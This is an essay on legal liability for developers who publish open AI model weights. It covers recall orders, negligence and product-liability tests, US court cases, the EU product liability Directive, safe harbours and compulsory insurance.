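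If a released model helps criminals, they have no reason to install a version that fixes the problem. A corrected version may still be worth publishing, because deployers can switch to it and new users will usually download the latest version. A warning about this kind of problem needs more care, because a detailed description also shows people how to misuse the model. The developer could give the details to defenders and officials first, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

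A law could also require the developer to take down its own copies of the model, and ask platforms to do the same, within a day or two of an official order. An earlier order achieves more because fewer people have copies and fewer modified versions exist. For a popular model, even a day may be too long. Withdrawal also inconveniences businesses that rely on the model, so issuing an order should require evidence that continued distribution adds to the danger. That will be hard to show when equivalent models are freely available.

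### Knowledge and control

Slater concludes from the California debates that obligations should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control". He objects to laws that treat every developer as if it ran a central service, but he does not want to exempt open development from regulation. SB 1000 mostly follows his principle. The developer passes on what it happens to know, the licensee repairs what it has changed, and a platform removes files that it knows to be unlawful.

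The obvious objection is that this leaves nobody responsible for anonymous misuse. The developer owes nothing because it doesn't know who pixelwren is and can't control what pixelwren does, and no authority can find pixelwren, who has both the knowledge and the control. WITNESS raised a similar concern when it warned against a regime in which developers meet a real standard while licensees who break the rules face no consequences. It feared that the public would see marks on only some AI content and learn to distrust the marks altogether.

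Moving the duty to the developer would not help, because the developer would be no better able to stop pixelwren and could protect itself only by not publishing. Criminal law still applies to people who use a model to defraud or attack someone, and the police sometimes identify anonymous offenders. But punishment comes after the harm, so it is a weak safeguard when the potential harm is very large.

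The principle also creates poor incentives if legislators apply it only to the period after release. A developer that has no duty to monitor, and acquires duties only when it learns of a problem, has a reason not to look. Requiring developers to keep an address for complaints and read what arrives there would weaken that incentive at little cost. The incentive created by tying duties to control is harder to remove. Before publishing, a developer has complete control of its model and knows it is about to give most of that control away. If its duties shrink with its control, it can escape them by publishing. Legislators can avoid this by also applying Slater's test to the decision to publish, when the developer can foresee that some users will be anonymous and can still withhold the weights.

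## Can liability for harm bind those who publish weights?

People harmed by a published model can sue its developer over decisions it made while it still had the only copies. They don't have to show that the developer could have recalled the weights or monitored the model's users. Lawfare points out that the prospect of damages gives AI companies a reason to adopt safer practices, so liability can affect a release years before anyone files a lawsuit.

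Negligence is the more general kind of claim. The victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. One well-known test, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes is debated, treats skipping a precaution as negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would reduce the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could filter virology out of its training data for $2 million, which would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by half a percentage point. The precaution would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. If an equally capable unfiltered model were already online, filtering might cut the chance by only a twentieth of a point, or $500,000 of expected harm, and skipping it would be reasonable. Marginal risk therefore matters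 in negligence law too.

Product liability applies to those who sell or distribute a defective product. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists manufacturing errors, bad design and inadequate warnings as the three kinds of defect. Every download of a model is identical, so a claim about weights would usually concern the design. Lawyers call product liability "strict" because in principle the victim needn't prove negligence. But American courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the designer was negligent.

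### Is a free download a product?

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let the claim proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect was in its design, according to *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025).

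That ruling binds only the parties, and other decisions conflict. A California trial judge held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against them to continue. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In February 2026 a California court grouped several lawsuits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), but this did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In October, in suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI was still denying that it is, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

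All these cases concern hosted services. Even if a court treated weights as a product, the victim would still have to show that the developer distributed them commercially. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a Yale law professor argues that a free release may qualify if the developer hopes to profit from it indirectly. He cites a Restatement (a summary of the law that many judges follow) that covers people who give products away to promote another business. A release without a commercial motive almost certainly falls outside product liability. Negligence law covers both kinds of release, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds.

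The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly makes software, including AI systems, a product. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), and it applies to products first marketed after that date. Models already on the European market, probably including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, stay under a 1985 directive that left the status of software uncertain. A substantially modified version marketed later counts as a new product.

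The new Directive exempts free and open-source software, provided that its makers or suppliers are not acting commercially. Some open-weight models may not count as free and open-source, because the exemption covers only software that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, and whose source code is openly shared. A model with a restrictive licence like Llama's would probably not qualify, even if a charity released it.

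The meaning of "commercial" matters more for companies. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Posting a file on an open repository does not by itself put it on the market, and the Directive presumes that nonprofits act non-commercially. But supplying a product for free can still be commercial, as in the Directive's example of products supplied in a sponsoring campaign.

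A company such as Moonshot or Z.ai, which publishes weights and sells hosted access to the same models, probably acts commercially when it publishes the weights, because the free download advertises the paid service. The company could reply that anyone can use the download without buying anything or giving up any data. No court has yet had to decide this question. A university that publishes a research model has a much better claim to the exclusion. If a manufacturer builds that model into a product, the manufacturer is liable for its defects.

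### Does someone else's act break the chain?

Victims must also show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's failure. This is hard with open weights because the developer has no logs of how people used the model. Even if investigators find the model on an attacker's machine, the developer can argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a different one.

Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan suggests that strong evidence of carelessness could similarly help a victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack whose evidence of causation is incomplete.

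The developer can also argue that a later criminal act broke the chain of causation, a defence that often works for ordinary products. Courts have been reluctant to hold shops responsible for buyers who misuse cars or guns, and Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that a developer should pay merely because its model taught a novice the coding skills to rob a crypto wallet. But the defence fails when the conduct was careless because it risked such a crime. In 2008, for example, Florida's supreme court recognised that those who hold anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

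The same issue arises when a stranger modifies the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer should be able to blame someone who bypassed its safeguards only if the method was sophisticated, since otherwise weak safeguards would give the developer a defence. On that view, the developer of an open-weight model can rarely use the removal of refusals as a defence, because removing them is easy and expected.

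A developer could still say that it didn't foresee the particular crime. In the Florida State litigation, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer that publishes its weights knows even less about individual users, but victims could reply that it was careless to give up the ability to watch for such plans.

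Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers both a model's original developer and anyone who strips its safeguards. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so either the developer or the modifier could argue that a criminal who misused the model was at fault.

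### Who could be sued for one attack

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights under the MIT licence and also sells hosted access to the model. An engineer removes the model's refusals as a hobby and posts the altered version on a hosting platform. A criminal gang downloads that version and uses it to shut down a hospital's records system, and a patient dies. The table shows whom the patient's family could sue.

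| Defendant | Negligence in the United States | US product liability | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Possible, if reasonable care before release would have prevented the death | Possible, if the court treats the weights as a product | Possible, if the model was defective |
| Engineer | Stronger, because she removed the safeguard herself | Unlikely, because she had no commercial motive | Probably excluded for the same reason |
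| Platform | Weak, unless perhaps it ignored a specific warning | Unlikely | Only in limited circumstances |
| Gang | Clearly liable for deliberate wrongdoing | Not needed | Not needed |

The family might also sue the hospital if ordinary security would have stopped the attack. In the United States, the platform would probably invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from many claims over what their users post. In Europe, a platform that counts as a distributor can become liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the platform doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A platform that acts only as an intermediary generally avoids this liability.

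The hospital could not use the Directive to recover its own losses, because only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used for work. The Directive therefore does not cover most of the financial damage from an attack on a business.

In Europe, the family's claim against the developer would depend on whether the model lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If it did, the gang's crime would not reduce the developer's liability. The developer would argue that the model was safe until the engineer altered it, and the Directive generally excuses a manufacturer from liability for defects that arise after it puts a product on the market.

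But the Directive makes an exception for substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control, which it defines to include modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". The MIT licence lets anyone modify the model. Read literally, the Directive could make a commercial developer liable for strangers' changes just because its licence allowed them. A court might instead require consent to the particular change, since a general licence gives the developer no power over what people do with the model.

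If the engineer had sold the altered model, she could have become its manufacturer under the Directive, but only if she had substantially modified it outside the original developer's control. Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, a change is substantial only if it increases or alters the danger and the original manufacturer had not foreseen it in its risk assessment. Oddly, a developer that tests what happens when people remove its model's refusals could therefore help the engineer avoid liability as a manufacturer, because the developer would have foreseen the change.

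### Can the developer pay?

A victim who wins in court recovers little if the defendant has no money. In the hospital case, the gang may be abroad and the engineer may have few assets. Under the Directive, a victim can collect the full sum from any one of several liable businesses, so in practice victims pursue the richest. But a small developer can publish a model that causes far more damage than the developer could ever pay for.

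Limited assets also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a company has $20 million and its planned release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company's expected payment is $200,000. A precaution that cost $150,000 and halved the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would save the company $100,000 in expected payments, so the company would skip it. Under negligence, taking the precaution could free the company from liability and save it $200,000.

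This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability. But neither rule would persuade this company to spend $1 million on the same precaution, even though the precaution would still be well worth the money to everyone else.

Victims may be unable to recover damages from a foreign developer, even a rich one. The Directive lets them sue an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, but a model that people download straight from a Chinese company may have neither. The AI Act makes this more likely by exempting many providers of open-source models from having to appoint a representative.

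### Should openness be a defence?

David Atkinson argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) that open-source models should meet the same legal standards as closed ones. Atkinson, a business-school lecturer, was previously a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models. He sees little evidence that open-source models benefit society more, and points out that they too can enable abuse. He would exempt only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

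Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares an exemption from liability to the old rule that victims could not sue charities, which courts have largely abandoned. People who give something away still have to take care, even if they do it out of generosity. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open systems to encourage their development, while accepting that openness may increase misuse.

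Opponents of liability worry most that developers would have to pay for harm caused by other people's modifications. A company that hosts a model can turn away risky customers or charge them more, but a company that gives the weights away can do neither. It also earns nothing directly from most of the people who benefit. If it were liable for every harmful modification, even a small chance of a large judgment could outweigh whatever it gained from publishing.

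Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible, but he shares part of the concern. He gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. He argues that the university should pay, but that the original developer should not unless the developer had reason to expect such carelessness.

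Atkinson and Choi make a good case against exempting open models from liability, but that doesn't mean developers should pay for whatever strangers do with their models. *Responsibility follows control* (2026) proposes that developers answer for training and release, product builders for how they deploy a model, and users for deliberate misuse. Ordinary negligence law can divide much of the responsibility this way. The prediction that liability would end open releases is persuasive if developers must pay for harm from every modification, but much less so if they are liable only when they fail to take reasonable care before publishing.

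### Foreseeable misuse, safe harbours and insurance

A legislature could limit developers' liability to foreseeable misuse. This would exclude less than it seems to, because any developer can foresee that people will remove a model's refusals and use it for fraud or hacking, even if the particular crime is usually unforeseeable. A clearer statute could make developers liable for specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and for modifications that cost less than a stated amount. Judges can also restrict the duty of care case by case, but developers would not know the limits until after publishing.

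Another option is to protect developers that meet a testing standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give developers that accept private oversight immunity (a "safe harbour") from tort claims over users' misuse. They would still have to comply with statutes such as consumer protection laws. As an alternative, the paper suggests a rebuttable presumption, under which courts would assume that a participating developer was not liable unless the victim proved otherwise.

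Such protection could encourage developers to test more, because thorough testing would protect them in court. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since an alarming test result can become evidence against them. For open-weight models, the testing standard would have to include versions with the refusals removed. A presumption seems better than full immunity because victims could still win by showing that the developer hid a result or ignored a known attack.

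EU member states could not offer this protection against claims under the Directive, which forbids national laws that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability, even by capping damages. If a developer breaks a mandatory safety rule, such as a testing requirement, that is meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. Complying with safety rules is relevant to whether a product is defective, but it doesn't guarantee immunity.

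Compulsory insurance would address the problem of developers that can't pay damages. A law could require a developer to hold, say, $100 million of cover before publishing a model above a capability threshold. The insurer would have its own reason to demand tests, and could charge less for a model with durable safeguards.

Insurers probably would not sell such cover at a reasonable price. They have little claims history and can't see who uses the model, and one release could lead to thousands of claims at once. California's supreme court had a similar concern in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), when it refused to hold the manufacturer of a nondefective component liable for harm caused by other companies' products. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against unknown hazards in every product their parts might be used with. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) also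 treats the availability of insurance as relevant to how much AI liability it is reasonable to impose.

If no insurer offered the required cover, the law would in effect ban the release, and universities and small companies would probably lose cover first. A compensation fund would avoid that. The Directive already lets member states use one when the liable businesses are insolvent, preferably financed without public money. Commercial developers could pay into the fund before each large release. A flat fee would compensate victims without rewarding care, so the fee should depend on how the model performs in tests after its safeguards have been removed.
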